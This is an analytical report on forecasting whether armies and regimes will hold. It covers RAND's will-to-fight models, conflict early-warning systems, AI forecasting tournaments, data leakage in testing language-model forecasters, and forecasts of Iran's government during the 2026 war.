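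The unit model has 29 factors and 61 subfactors at five levels, from the individual soldier to society. They include desperation, revenge, cohesion, leadership and corruption. An analyst studying a particular battle can add nine more, such as terrain, fatigue and allies. Connable recommends that for each factor the analyst enter:

- a rating, for example from 1 (weakens the disposition to fight) to 20 (strengthens it);
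- the evidence, with its source, and an explanation of the rating;
- any gaps in the evidence;
- any recommendations for influencing the factor.

He advises against scales with an odd number of points, because they tempt people to choose the middle. He also suggests reviewing some factors more often than others. A state's culture changes slowly, but analysts need to check supplies of food and ammunition often.

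Such a form would have been useful in Afghanistan in 2021. Under "unit support", an analyst would have had to say whether isolated garrisons could expect ammunition once the aircraft contractors had left, or admit that nobody knew. But the analyst would still have had to decide how much a bad rating for supplies should count against a good one for cohesion. Connable says no factor is necessarily more important than another, so two analysts could agree on every rating and still disagree about whether the unit would hold.

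The government model, set out by McNerney, Connable and colleagues, in *National Will to Fight*, has 15 variables:

| Type | Variables |
|---|---|
| Factors in leaders' decisions | Stakes, cohesion, civil-military relations, popular support, allies, leverage, capabilities |
| Contexts | Government type, national identity, resilience, conflict duration |
| Mechanisms for influencing will | Engagement, indoctrination and messaging, pressures, casualties |

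McNerney and colleagues expect a country with more of the factors in its favour to have a stronger will to fight. They also conclude that strong democracies and totalitarian states are better at continuing to fight than troubled democracies and mixed regimes. Some factors can work either way. Heavy casualties, for example, can weaken a government's will but in some cases are more likely to strengthen it, so the analyst still has to judge which effect applies. Listing allies as a factor helps because it makes an analyst consider the outside support that forecasters tend to take for granted.

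RAND also used simulations to show that will to fight matters. Most American military combat simulations left out fear, so their soldiers never panicked or ran. Connable and colleagues found that adding will to fight always changed the outcome. *Human Behavior Representation Using the RAND Will to Fight Model* (Hodges, Connable and colleagues, 2019) describes 7,840 runs of an army infantry simulation. In one series of battles, at least one soldier in ten fled. Including will to fight shifted results by at least 10%, often by 20% or 30%, and in a few cases by about 60%.

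These results are less surprising than they sound, because a simulation in which soldiers can run away will almost inevitably differ from one in which they cannot. The runs show that including soldiers' will to fight changes a simulation's results, but not that it makes them more accurate. They also provide little evidence about RAND's 29 factors, because the soldiers' reactions came from a psychological model that Steven Silver had developed for *Close Combat*, a commercial computer game.

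RAND then began building its own factors into the software, starting with a tabletop game about the battles for Mosul. It represented the influence of comrades with a formula in which a soldier's next level of will is

(*a* × the weighted average of his comrades' will) + ((1 − *a*) × his own initial will)

Here *a* is the weight a soldier gives to others. If he starts at 0.8, gives others a weight of 0.5, and his comrades' average falls to 0.4, his own will drops to 0.6. Under this formula, a small change in one man produces a small change in the rest. But in Mark Granovetter's threshold model, a change in one soldier could determine whether the whole army dissolved. The choice of formula therefore partly determines whether a simulation can produce a sudden collapse.

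Hodges and colleagues said they would need to tune the software against real-world results, but little suitable data existed. Connable's 2022 account of both models also gives no results from forecasts made in advance. A test would be fairly simple to design. One group of analysts would fill in the forms before forecasting whether particular armies would hold, another group would forecast without the forms, and researchers would compare the two groups' Brier scores. Reviewers could also use the written ratings to see which factors the analysts had misjudged.

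### Forecasting violence

Models that forecast political violence are easier to check, because they predict events that people can count. In 1994 the US government set up the State Failure Task Force, a group of academics funded by the CIA and later renamed the Political Instability Task Force. In 2010 Jack Goldstone and colleagues published a model from this work that estimated the risk of civil war or an abrupt breakdown of government. It used a country's regime type, infant mortality, conflict in neighbouring countries and state discrimination against minorities. It distinguished countries that became unstable from those that stayed stable two years in advance, with more than 80% accuracy.

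Such a model can still raise many false alarms, because outbreaks are rare. If there are 20 outbreaks in 1,000 cases, and a model flags 80% of them but also 20% of the quiet cases, it will give 16 correct warnings and 196 false ones. Only about 8% of its warnings will be right. That is nearly four times the base rate of 2%, which could help an official decide which countries to watch, but it is far too low to justify acting as if war were coming.

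Newer models use more data and update more often. The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), led by Håvard Hegre at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, forecasts deaths from fighting month by month, up to three years ahead, for whole countries and for map squares about 55 kilometres wide. Its inputs include past conflict and conditions that make conflict more likely, such as nearby oil or diamonds that rebels could sell. The UN Development Programme and the European Union's diplomatic service use it, according to The Economist's *AI models are being used to predict conflict* (2026).

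CAST, a model run by the monitoring organisation ACLED, forecasts organised political violence up to six months ahead. ACLED employs about 150 researchers to record battles, riots, attacks on civilians and other events around the world, and CAST combines these records with indicators such as infant mortality and peace talks. It correctly forecast that the Brazilian state of Ceará would have two battles, four attacks on civilians and no bombings in July 2023. ACLED's chief data scientist, Katayoun Kishi, chose this example, and one chosen success is little evidence of the model's general accuracy. But the forecast was exact enough for anyone to score, unlike most public statements about an army's morale.

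Corrado Scognamillo, who works on crisis risk at the UN Development Programme, told The Economist that his team finds only three publicly available models useful, including VIEWS and CAST, and only after a conflict has begun. He thinks all models are unreliable at predicting new conflicts, because the data often miss what triggers them. For example, growing inequality may matter less than a change in how people see it.

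Kishi's explanation of what drives the forecasts fits his experience. She says the best predictor of conflict is past conflict, which makes a model much more informative about a province that had ten battles last month than about one that has been quiet for years. A model can therefore do well by predicting that the near future will resemble the recent past, much like the analyst who forecast every month that Germany would still be fighting. But a minister often most needs to know when that pattern will break.

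Publishing a forecast can also change what happens. Scognamillo worries that a prediction of unrest could tempt a government to crack down first, or expose people it identifies as vulnerable. The International Organisation for Migration, a UN body, published its forecast of displacement in Somalia in April 2026 with less geographical detail than it had available.

VIEWS and CAST forecast violence, which can fall when one side stops resisting. This is their main limitation for an analyst asking whether an army will hold. In 2021, some Afghan outposts surrendered after private deals, without a final battle. A model trained to forecast the number of battles could have shown some of those districts becoming calmer while the army there was collapsing.

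## How well do AI systems forecast world events?

VIEWS and CAST can forecast only what their data cover, such as battles and deaths, while a language model can attempt any question someone can put into words, including whether an army will still hold a capital on a given date. In 2026 the best systems built on language models forecast world events about as well as professional forecasters. There is much less evidence about how well they forecast war and politics, and almost none about morale.

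### From a question to a probability

Metaculus runs dozens of forecasting programs, or bots, on one standard method, and outside developers enter their own. Ben Wilson of Metaculus describes the method in *FutureEval Spring Results*:

1. The bot receives a question, some background and the exact rules for settling the answer.
2. It searches for recent news and adds a summary to the question.
3. A language model reads all of this. Its instructions are to note how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer, and then to give a probability. They add that good forecasters lean towards the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly.
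4. The bot repeats the third step, five times in Metaculus's version, and combines the estimates.
5. Some developers then adjust the result to correct for overconfidence or underconfidence.

Suppose the five estimates of the probability that an army will hold are 62%, 70%, 71%, 74% and 90%. A bot that takes the median gets 71%, because the outlying 90% doesn't pull the median up. If the bot's past forecasts have been too close to 50%, its developer might then raise the odds to a power, such as 1.5. This changes the odds from 2.45 to 1 (71%) to 3.83 to 1 (79%). A power below 1 moves the forecast towards 50% instead. Bot makers disagree about whether pushing forecasts towards the extremes helps, and the right adjustment depends on the bot's past errors.

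The five estimates are not fully independent, because one model makes them all from the same news. Taking the median reduces random variation between runs but doesn't correct a mistake they all share. Some developers therefore mix models from different companies. The best open-source bot in the spring 2026 tournament included xAI's Grok because Grok's errors differed from the other models' errors.

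Stronger systems also do more research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a Cassi AI system that splits a question into smaller ones, searches for each, and filters out old or irrelevant results. Several models then answer the question, and another model weighs their reasoning to produce the final forecast. Many bot makers told Metaculus that the quality of research limits their results. This is worrying for forecasts about armies, whose real condition seldom appears in the news.

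### The standing in late 2026

Always being right about whether the sun will rise shows no forecasting skill, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out. Tournaments therefore compare forecasters on the same questions.

In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). No AI had won it before. On 20 August, late in the contest, bots held five of the top ten places, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). De Neufville works with a company that enters bots, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. In the summer of 2025, one of Metaculus's own bots finished 37th of 551, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026*.

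Winning one contest takes some luck, especially when many bots enter. A better comparison comes from FutureEval, a Metaculus series in which a team of the ten best bots faces a team of ten professional forecasters. Metaculus picks the bots by their results on other questions, so a lucky run on the shared questions cannot earn a place. The score for each question is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

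where both probabilities are the ones given to the answer that proved correct. If the professionals gave it 70% and the bots 60%, the bots score −15.4. The table shows the bots' average in each season, from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The last column converts it into the probability the bots would have given to the correct answer if the professionals had given it 70%.

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent of the professionals' 70% |
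|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

The summer gap is so small that chance could easily have produced it. The best individual forecasters are still human, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot, but people took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team did not help, as a team of all 274 scored −12.08. An agency therefore could not get a good forecast just by averaging every system it could buy.

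The claim that AI has caught up is more contested on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark. In October 2025 the best model there had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. In July 2026 the institute announced that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters. It acknowledged that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to the use of these old predictions as a baseline. Good Judgment has a stake in the dispute because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound. The institute planned a new round with human forecasters for the autumn. Good Judgment also cites Metaculus's finding that professionals had led the bots "by a large margin". That was true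 in 2025, but the two groups were nearly level in both seasons of 2026.

Another criticism, which matters more for forecasting morale, is that some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets and entrants can see the market price. A system that largely copies an accurate price will look skilled. *The Copier Line* calculates that 442 of 527 entrants did worse than the price they saw and that none demonstrably beat it. An analyst asking whether one corps of a foreign army will hold usually has no price to copy.

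### Results on war and politics

In Wilson's spring analysis, the bots did better than the professionals on questions with numerical answers, scoring 3.47, but worse on yes-or-no questions, scoring −2.51. Whether an army will hold is a yes-or-no question, though Wilson cautions that these samples are small.

Most evidence on accuracy by subject comes from older models. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2025) tested four models on 150 questions about events from the first seven months of 2025, with 25 questions in each of six categories. When given no news, the models were on the right side of 50% in 84–88% of geopolitics questions, 64–72% of domestic politics questions and 40–56% of finance questions. The geopolitics result may overstate the models' skill, because dramatic events seldom happen by a given deadline, so a forecaster can often be right by answering no.

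The Brier scores in that study are harder to trust. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly, yet its Brier score was 0.40. If it had always given at least 50% probability to the answer it chose, its score could have been no worse than 0.34, because a correct answer would score at most 0.25 and a wrong one at most 1. When the model answered "no", it probably sometimes reported its confidence in that answer instead of the probability of "yes", which the scoring used.

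Giving models news did not reliably improve their forecasts. With up to ten news extracts per question, three of the four models did worse on geopolitics than they had without news, and the fourth did no better. One model had correctly rated it unlikely that American tariffs on China would pass 150% by the end of June, but reversed its answer after reading headlines that called the rise likely. Reports that a city is about to fall could mislead a model in the same way.

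*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) studied escalation in 22 countries. It counted a month as an escalation if deaths exceeded the recent level by more than 30%. Two 2024 models, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o, received only the country's name and the dates. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the countries with the least news coverage per violent event, such as Myanmar and South Sudan. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in any of the 120 cases from the most covered countries, and missed five real escalations, including Israel's in October 2023. The models in effect labelled countries as violent or calm instead of distinguishing between months, as the task required.

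A simple statistical formula did better than either model, using 11 figures about recent violence but not the name of the country. On a measure that balances false alarms against misses, where 1 is a perfect score, it scored 0.40, compared with 0.37 for Llama and 0.33 for GPT-4o. Always predicting escalation also scored 0.33. When Nemkova gave the models three months of event counts, their scores fell further, to 0.25 and 0.17. Current systems are much stronger and search the news, so these results are weak evidence of their accuracy. But uneven news coverage will remain a problem, because better search cannot find reports that nobody wrote. Israel received more than 200 times as many English-language articles per violent event as Myanmar.

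In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) asked newer models about the first days of the Iran war. They found the models more reliable on economics and logistics than on political signals and unstable leadership, which are closer to will to fight.

### Simulated respondents

Some researchers use language models to imitate people pollsters cannot reach. They write a short profile of a person, such as a 40-year-old farmer from the north with two sons in the army, and ask the model to answer a survey question as that person would. They repeat this for thousands of profiles that together match the census and add up the answers.

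In *Out of One, Many* (2023), Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the profiles of real American survey respondents, and its answers closely matched how those people said they had voted. Later comparisons were less favourable. In 2024, James Bisbee and colleagues found that ChatGPT's average ratings of American social and political groups were close to the real survey's, but its simulated people varied less than the real respondents, and the relationships between their characteristics and opinions were often wrong.

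Results are worse outside the United States. In *Vox Populi, Vox AI?* (2025), Leah von der Heyde and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the profiles of people in a German election survey. The model overstated support for the Greens and the Left, and it captured typical partisans but missed what influenced other voters. In a study of the 2024 European Parliament elections, the same group found that accuracy varied between countries and languages, and that the model needed detailed information about each person's attitudes to do better. When the subjects are enemy soldiers, those attitudes are what the analyst is trying to find out.

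The most successful simulation of survey respondents also depends on real people's answers. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and built a simulated copy of each person from the transcript. The copies matched the participants' survey answers 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. An agency that could interview enemy soldiers this extensively could ask them about their morale directly, so it would have little need for simulated copies.

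Forecasts of an army's collapse would suffer especially if the simulated people varied too little. A simulation that gets the average soldier right but omits the extremes could miss the few men whose early departure leads others to leave, then still others as the numbers grow, and so wrongly show a stable army. Even a perfect imitation would go out of date when circumstances changed, as the FSB's polls in Ukraine did.

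### Reading mood from posts, calls and images

Software can also look for signs of people's mood in messages and images. A typical system collects messages, translates them, uses a model to label each one with a mood such as anger or hope, and tracks the totals over time. Forecasters widely search social media for discontent this way, according to The Economist's *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt* (2026). Some also analyse satellite, drone and surveillance camera images for changes in traffic or in how protesters gather and disperse. The University of the German Armed Forces in Munich is building such analysis into a forecasting system for the defence ministry.

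Fake accounts can swamp these totals. Jack Rooney, who runs an intelligence firm in Dubai, told The Economist that disinformation is making social media a poorer guide to what will happen. He has an interest in saying this because his firm sells reports from human sources, but the problem is plausible in any war where both sides want to look confident. Fear also distorts the totals, since people hide their opinions from a regime that punishes dissent. The Soufan Centre, a New York research group, tries to get around this by going undercover in the group chats of organisations that advocate violence.

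Intercepted calls are more candid. WIRED reported in April 2022 that the American company Primer had adapted its software to transcribe, translate and search Russian radio traffic from Ukraine. This lets a few analysts cover far more conversations, but finding a complaint is easier than knowing what it predicts. To test whether a model's labels match soldiers' behaviour, an analyst would need the other army's records of desertion and sickness, like those Fennell used to check the British censors' reports.

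Images have a similar limitation. The Ukrainian agents who watched Russian units before the 2022 invasion had the facts right, but some of Zelensky's advisers drew the wrong inference from those facts, which better cameras would not have corrected.

### Why past wars make an unfair test

Current AI models have learned from text that describes the fall of Kabul, so giving one the news from 1 August 2021 and asking whether the city will fall that month is not a reliable test of its ability to forecast morale. This problem is called data leakage, the presence of a test's answers in the material a model was trained on or given.

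Telling a model to ignore what happened later does not solve the problem. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 477 Metaculus questions to nine models. Some of the events had happened before the models' training data ended, and the rest happened afterwards. The researchers told the models to use only what people knew before January 2023. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done about equally well on both groups. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap between the groups, and only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because models learn more about heavily reported events.

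Li and colleagues checked whether the later questions were harder by looking at how people had done on them. Human forecasters scored 0.232 (lower is better) on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, while the models scored 0.11 and 0.24. The researchers also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024, a period that only one model's training covered. That model scored 0.136 and the other 0.204, although the other was slightly better on questions that were new to both.

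Readers cannot detect the leak from a model's explanation. When asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024, one model wrote that the chance was 10–20% based on history, then answered 4%. It may have had good reasons to go lower, but knowledge of the outcome may also have influenced its answer. Models trained to reason at length gave the cleanest explanations but had the largest gaps.

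Outcomes can also leak through the search for news and the choice of questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) found that search engines set to return only older pages still favour pages that later events made important. A search of 2021 articles about airfields near Kyiv might rank Hostomel first because of the battle there in 2022. A model that knows it is taking a test in 2025 can also work out that the answer to whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100 must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Someone who writes questions about famous sieges will choose many that ended in a surprise.

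One response is to estimate how much leakage improves a score and subtract it. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) makes this estimate from the time between each event and the end of the model's training, and from a measure of difficulty such as the forecast people made at the time. Because the correction applies to an average over many questions, it cannot show whether a model would have foreseen a particular event such as the fall of Kabul. Testing a model's foresight on particular events requires wars that began after its training ended, or questions whose answers nobody yet knows.

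### How many questions a test needs

Fair questions about collapsing armies accumulate slowly, so a test may be too small to show which forecaster is better. Suppose an AI system and a team of analysts answer the same questions, and the AI's Brier score is truly better by 0.05 on average. On individual questions the difference varies widely, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard error, which is the typical error in the measured average, is

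0.3 ÷ √(number of questions)

| Questions | Standard error | True gap of 0.05, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.067 | 0.7 |
| 50 | 0.042 | 1.2 |
| 144 | 0.025 | 2.0 |
| 576 | 0.0125 | 4.0 |

With 20 questions, the typical error is larger than the gap, so the analysts could easily come out ahead by luck. Researchers usually want a gap of about two standard errors before they treat it as real, which takes 144 questions here. Even then, the measured gap would be smaller than two standard errors about half the time. An 80% chance of reaching that threshold would take about 280 questions. A smaller true gap of 0.02, the lead superforecasters had over the best model in October 2025, would take 900 questions to reach two standard errors.

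The FutureEval comparison in spring 2026 used 99 questions. Its 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the result is consistent with either a clear lead for the professionals or a modest one for the bots.

These sums assume that each question is a separate test, but questions about one war tend to share an answer. If an army holds in March, it will probably hold in April as well, and a forecaster who misjudged it once will misjudge it repeatedly. Suppose a test has 144 questions, 12 from each of 12 wars, and the differences in score within a war have a correlation of 0.3. The test then carries as much information as

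144 ÷ (1 + 11 × 0.3) ≈ 33

independent questions. Writing more questions about the same 12 wars would help only a little, because even an unlimited number would never be worth more than 40.

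## How did officials, markets and AI systems judge Iran in 2026?

The Iran war of 2026 began too late to be in the training data of the AI models available that spring, so it is a fairer test of them than past wars. Intelligence officials, traders on a betting site and several AI systems all forecast how Iran's government would hold up, which allows a comparison of different kinds of forecaster on one case.

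### The war so far

Iran's rulers already looked weak. Israel and the United States had bombed the country in a 12-day war in June 2025, and in January 2026 the security forces killed thousands of protesters. The main events since then are:

- **28 February:** American and Israeli strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other senior officials and commanders.
- **8 March:** Iran's leading clerics chose his son, Mojtaba Khamenei, to succeed him.
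- **8 April:** A ceasefire mediated by Pakistan began. Peace talks then failed, and the United States blockaded Iran's ports.
- **June:** The two governments signed an interim agreement. WTOP News' *The Latest* (2026) found negotiators in Switzerland on 21 June, working out its details. A week later, after days of strikes, the two sides agreed to stop attacking each other, according to The Straits Times' *Iran, US agree to halt attacks and renew talks* (2026).
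- **8 July:** Fighting resumed.
- **19 November:** The US Senate rejected a war-powers resolution by 51 votes to 48. President Trump said he would "see what happens after January 1", The Delaware Dispatch's *270 days, 23 U.S. dead, 2 carriers* (2026) reported.
- **7 December:** Talks had stalled. The two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the first weeks, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026).

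The Islamic Republic has outlasted its leader by more than nine months. Bucy (2026) notes in *Tehran is a Different Beast Now* that the new leader's whereabouts and health are uncertain. But Sleiman (2026) reports in *The Militant Republic of Iran* that he appointed a new group of hardline military leaders in early August.

### What officials expected

In February, the National Intelligence Council completed an assessment of a possible war. *U.S. intel assessment* (Price and Jalonick, 2026), an Associated Press report, described the classified finding, citing two people familiar with it. The council judged that neither limited air strikes nor a longer campaign was likely to bring in a new government, even if the attackers killed Iran's leaders. It saw no opposition group strong or united enough to take over, and expected the establishment to try to preserve continuity if Khamenei died. The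 clerics chose his son eight days after his death, which fitted that expectation.

Others hoped for a revolt. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, encouraged Iranians to overthrow their rulers, and Trump had urged them to keep protesting, according to The Washington Institute's *Trump Told Iranians to Keep Protesting. Then He Abandoned Their Cause*. Such public appeals are weak evidence of what a leader privately expects, because he may make them to help cause a revolt.

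A guest commentary for RUSI describes a scenario called "Trump Gets Lucky", which would have required four steps. The strikes would kill the leadership on the first day, and the public would then unite in rebellion. The bombing would also break the Revolutionary Guard, which protects the regime, and the regular army would stay neutral, as it did in the 1979 revolution. The first step happened. If each of the other three had a 50% chance once the earlier ones had occurred, the chance of all three after Khamenei's death was still only 12.5%.

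The council has been right about the government so far, but nobody can score its forecast exactly. In American agencies' written estimates, "unlikely" means a chance of 20–45%, which would give a Brier score between 0.04 and 0.20 if the government survived. "Not likely" is the reporters' paraphrase, and the council may have used a stronger phrase. The forecast as reported also had no end date.

The council reached this unwelcome finding even though Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, had fired its acting chair the year before, after the release of a memo that contradicted the administration's case for deporting Venezuelans. Pressure to please superiors therefore does not always determine what an estimate concludes, though outsiders cannot tell whether it softened this one.

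Price and Jalonick do not establish what Trump was told. Even if he knew of the finding, his decision to attack would not show that he disbelieved it. His administration also gave Iran's nuclear programme and missiles as reasons for the war, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, said regime change was not the aim, although Trump said he wanted to see it. The administration did suggest it could achieve its objectives within weeks, and that forecast has turned out to be poor.

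By August, analysts outside government were asking whether Iran's leaders would make concessions. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report August 17 2026* (2026) judged that the regime would rather continue or even escalate the fighting than make serious concessions. The institute's *Iran Update August 21 2026* (2026) found no sign that economic pressure had moved the top officials who opposed concessions, although officials managing the economy were warning that it could threaten the regime's stability. This is a careful reading because it separates economic hardship from willingness to stop fighting. The Atlantic Council's *Why Iran has not folded yet* (2026) argued that the Iran–Iraq War had shaped Iran's current leaders, who would fight back before giving in, but that time was not on their side. They have fought back so far, as it predicted, but its claim about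 time has no date and could still prove right many years from now.

### What traders expected

On Polymarket, a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens. If a contract on the regime's collapse costs 55 cents, traders collectively put the chance of collapse at roughly 55%. Arab News' *How long can Iran’s regime fight on?* (2026) describes such prices as percentages of gamblers, but a few large bettors can move a price more than many small ones.

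| Question | 28 February | 8 June |
|---|---|---|
| The regime survives the American operation | 59% | 99% |
| The regime collapses by the end of 2027 | 55% | 13% |

The first question seems to have had a deadline at the end of June. If so, traders gave the regime a 41% chance of falling within four months. It did not fall, so their Brier score was 0.17, which is mediocre but better than the 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. The 99% in June would score almost perfectly, but by then only three weeks were left and both governments were negotiating.

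Taken together, the two February prices also imply when traders expected the danger. If the regime got through June, its chance of falling in the following 18 months was

(0.55 − 0.41) ÷ 0.59 = 0.24

Traders saw more danger in the first four months than in the next 18. That pattern makes sense for a government under sudden attack, but the prices were too high if the National Intelligence Council was right. It is also unclear what time Arab News recorded the prices on 28 February, which matters because the supreme leader died that day.

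The 13% in June may overstate the danger that traders saw. Someone certain that the regime would survive could pay 87 cents for a contract worth $1 at the end of 2027, a return of about 9% a year. Traders who expect to earn more elsewhere will not buy it, so the market price of an unlikely, distant event can stay above its real probability.

### Losing a leader and losing a regime

A regime can hardly fall while its leader stays in power, but the leader can go and leave the regime standing. Suppose that before the attack an analyst gave an 80% chance that the strikes would kill Khamenei. If he died, the analyst thought, the regime had a 10% chance of falling, and if he lived, 2%. The chance that the regime would fall was then

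(0.8 × 0.10) + (0.2 × 0.02) = 0.084

The analyst would have been right to be confident about the first event and doubtful about the second. Anyone who used the 80% as a forecast of the regime's fall would have scored 0.64.

CENTCOM CSAG's *Iran After a Powerful Supreme Leader* (2026) introduces its subject as "post-collapse dynamics", which it then describes as how power would move once the supreme leader was gone. International officers in an analysis group at US Central Command wrote the paper in January, giving their own views. Planners need to think about how power would move, but the wording could lead a reader to believe that losing the leader would mean collapse.

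Low market odds on a leader can also be misread as a forecast that the regime will fall. *Iran War Assessment*, an anonymous online analysis by unmitigated-wisdom, reported that around 9 March Polymarket gave Mojtaba Khamenei only a 27% chance on its question about who would lead Iran. Israel had threatened to kill any successor, so traders could have expected him to be dead or replaced by the end of the year without expecting the Islamic Republic to end. The analyst thought the price far too low and put his chance of being the de facto leader on 31 December at 65–70%.

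### RAND's 20%

In May The Economist asked RAND whether a popular uprising was coming in Iran. RAND used Integrated Strategic Forecasting, an AI system it had completed in February. The system estimated a 20% chance that the regime would collapse or be replaced before 2027. The magazine noted that many experts would give a lower figure.

The answer was to a different question from the one The Economist describes asking. An uprising can fail, as January's protests did, and a coup can bring down a regime without an uprising. "Replacement" is also hard to judge. Bucy argues that the Tehran the world knew died with Ali Khamenei. If the Revolutionary Guard now holds the real power under a supreme leader who rarely appears, some judges might say the regime has already been replaced. A fair score needs a rule for what counts as replacement, written before anyone knows the outcome.

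The system used no classified information, and its inputs and outputs did not get the human vetting that is usual for a forecast commissioned by a government agency. Anthony Vassalo, who leads RAND's work on prediction technology, still called it "the better crystal ball" that policymakers had long sought. One published forecast is not enough to support that claim.

On 8 June Polymarket traders gave a 13% chance of collapse by the end of 2027, so if they were consistent, they gave no more than that for the end of 2026. Their forecast and RAND's were made a few weeks apart, and the condition for a "replacement" may be easier to meet than the one for a collapse. If the regime is still there on 31 December, RAND's system will score 0.04 and a 13% forecast would score 0.02, a difference too small to matter.

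### Five models at 11 moments

In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li and colleagues followed five language models through the first week of the war. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a small version of Gemini 3.1, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5, all weaker than the best systems of late 2026. The test worked as follows:

1. The researchers chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, partly by asking five people in the Middle East which events had most changed their view of the war.
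2. For each moment they collected news from 12 outlets published before it, from 158 articles at the first to 1,787 at the last, and cut the oldest if the total grew too long.
3. They asked each model three to five questions about what would happen next, 42 in all, and requested a probability. They asked each question once.
4. Two researchers read the answers and extracted the probabilities. They counted an event as having happened if it had occurred by the time of writing, at least a week later.

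They also asked five open questions at every moment, such as how the war would end, but did not score the answers. They scored each of the other 42 questions as one minus the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome. A 70% forecast scores 0.70 if the event happens and 0.30 if it does not, so always forecasting 50% would score 0.50.

| Subject | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
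| Outbreak and first retaliation | 13 | 0.74 |
| Spread to other countries, nuclear escalation | 13 | 0.67 |
| Energy and shipping | 9 | 0.79 |
| Political signals and Iran's leadership | 7 | 0.67 |
| All | 42 | 0.72 |

The lower score for politics may be because leaders' decisions are harder to forecast than gas prices, but it comes from only seven questions. The scoring rule also rewards exaggeration, unlike the Brier score. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% can expect to score 0.58, while one who says 100% can expect 0.70. The researchers acknowledge that assertive models may look better for this reason, and treat the scores as secondary to the models' reasoning.

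Two of the 42 questions come closest to morale. In one, the researchers asked on 28 February whether the conflict could trigger an "internal rebel army" in Iran. The models' average score was 0.51. The researchers do not report how they coded the outcome, but the average probability must have been either 49% or 51%. Individual forecasts varied widely, from 22% for Gemini to 65% for Claude and Qwen if the researchers coded the event as not having happened.

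The other question, on 3 March, was whether the change of leader could set off protests or unrest. The average score was 0.64, so the average probability was 36% if the researchers judged that it had not set off unrest and 64% if they judged that it had. Claude argued that the foreign attack had stirred nationalist feeling and so suppressed protest for the moment, but that unrest would become more likely as the war went on. This is a sensible argument, and if it is right, the answer depends on the date, so the question needed a deadline.

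The models scored worst, at 0.18, on whether Iran would withdraw from its nuclear non-proliferation commitments. Most of them rated withdrawal very likely, and the researchers concluded that the models had underestimated how much governments keep to such commitments even in an existential crisis.

The models' expectations about the length of the war also changed within days. The table gives the researchers' summaries of the answers.

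| Model | 27–28 February | 6 March |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | De-escalation in 1–4 weeks, an interim deal in 1–3 months | First real de-escalation in 2–4 weeks, then a frozen conflict |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Ceasefire framework in 2–8 weeks | Formal framework in 6–12 weeks |
| Gemini 3.1 | Decisive phase of 2–4 weeks, transfer of power in 1–3 months | High-intensity pressure for 4–8 weeks, hostilities over in 3–6 months |
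| Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5 | De-escalation and political transition in 2–6 weeks | De-escalation in 4–8 weeks, then a frozen conflict |

The ceasefire came on 8 April, less than five weeks after the last of these moments, so the later forecasts of a pause in four to eight weeks were good. Several earlier forecasts were only slightly too short. The forecasts of a lasting end were worse, since strikes were continuing in December. The "transition" that three models expected at first had disappeared from the summaries by 6 March. The word may have meant a new supreme leader, which Iran soon had, or the end of the Islamic Republic.

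On 6 March, Claude argued that nobody in Tehran had clear authority to negotiate, and Gemini argued that local commanders could ignore an order to stop. Iran agreed to a ceasefire a month later, so both seem to have overestimated how much the killing of Iran's leaders had damaged the chain of command.

The models' training ended before the war, but they still saw later news. When the researchers asked whether Iran would retaliate, as of 28 February, Claude's answer already mentioned Mojtaba Khamenei's appointment and Iranian missile strikes on American bases in five countries. News sites had probably updated some articles after publishing them, and the researchers downloaded the newer text under the old date. At least some of the scores are therefore too high, and nobody can say by how much without checking the articles.

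### The simulated commanders

An Israeli company, AskIt, tried to estimate what the Revolutionary Guard's leaders were thinking. It built simulated profiles of 122 senior commanders from their careers and life histories and asked them questions. Ynet's *60% of IRGC commanders don’t believe Iran will win, AI analysis shows* reports their answers on how the war would end:

- 38.5% foresaw crisis and collapse, which is 47 of the 122.
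- 35.2% foresaw victory and resistance.
- 22.1% foresaw deep structural change.
- 4.1% foresaw a ceasefire and reconstruction.

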